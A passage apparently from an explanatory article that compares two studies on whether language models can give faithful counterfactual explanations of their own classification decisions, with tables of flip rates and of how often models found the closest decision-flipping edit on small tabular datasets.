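| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Across all of Kalyvas and colleagues' settings, doubling a model's size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. They call this rate faithfulness, but it measures only validity. A model could reach 100% by replacing every negative review with a glowing one, without showing which words had mattered to the classifier's decision.

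They therefore also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, and what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. Larger models put more of their edits on these words, which makes their explanations more convincing to people but not necessarily more faithful.

With one prompt, the model had to list the words behind its decision before editing them. This prompt produced the best match with the human evidence in 15 of 20 settings. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also lowered the flip rate, but their full results are more mixed. Compared with the simplest prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 settings and fell in nine. It fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, so at least for those models, edits that looked more sensible were less likely to flip the decision.

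None of these measures shows whether a smaller edit would have been enough, since nobody can test every possible review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem with three small tables, each containing every permitted combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all. One described people by age and education, another houses by size and numbers of rooms and floors, and the third patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They turned each row into text and ran the model on it, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary. In such a dataset, the nearest opposite-class neighbour is also the closest point that flips the decision, because the dataset contains every possible input.

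When asked simply for a counterfactual, the seven language models tested nearly always gave a valid one, but it was far beyond the boundary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but on the house data its examples were farther away than necessary by 42% of the greatest possible distance. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest permitted value for every feature: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

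When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it, the models made the opposite mistake. On the income data, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Many edits were too small to reach the boundary, although the valid ones were usually close to it. The table shows how often five of the models found the exact closest flipped point under these instructions. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one.

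| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease | Picked the closest of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 72.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% | 100% |

These rates are far better than guessing among more than a thousand possible answers, but too low to rely on. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always picked the closest house, so difficulty with distances can't explain their failures. An unstable boundary can't explain all the models' failures either, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama, 91.4% of its failed edits failed every time.

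Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on the house data. The model compared distances correctly, but described the classifier as if it were a different system whose answers it couldn't predict. It never tried to predict its own answer to an edited case. Telling it to do so, with a six-step plan, raised the share of valid answers only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits overshot the boundary by slightly more than before.

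The two studies are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured whether a model could cross its boundary, and Mayne and colleagues measured whether it could find the nearest place to cross. All of these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For small tables like these, running the model on every row gives the exact answer, so nobody needs to rely on its own explanation.
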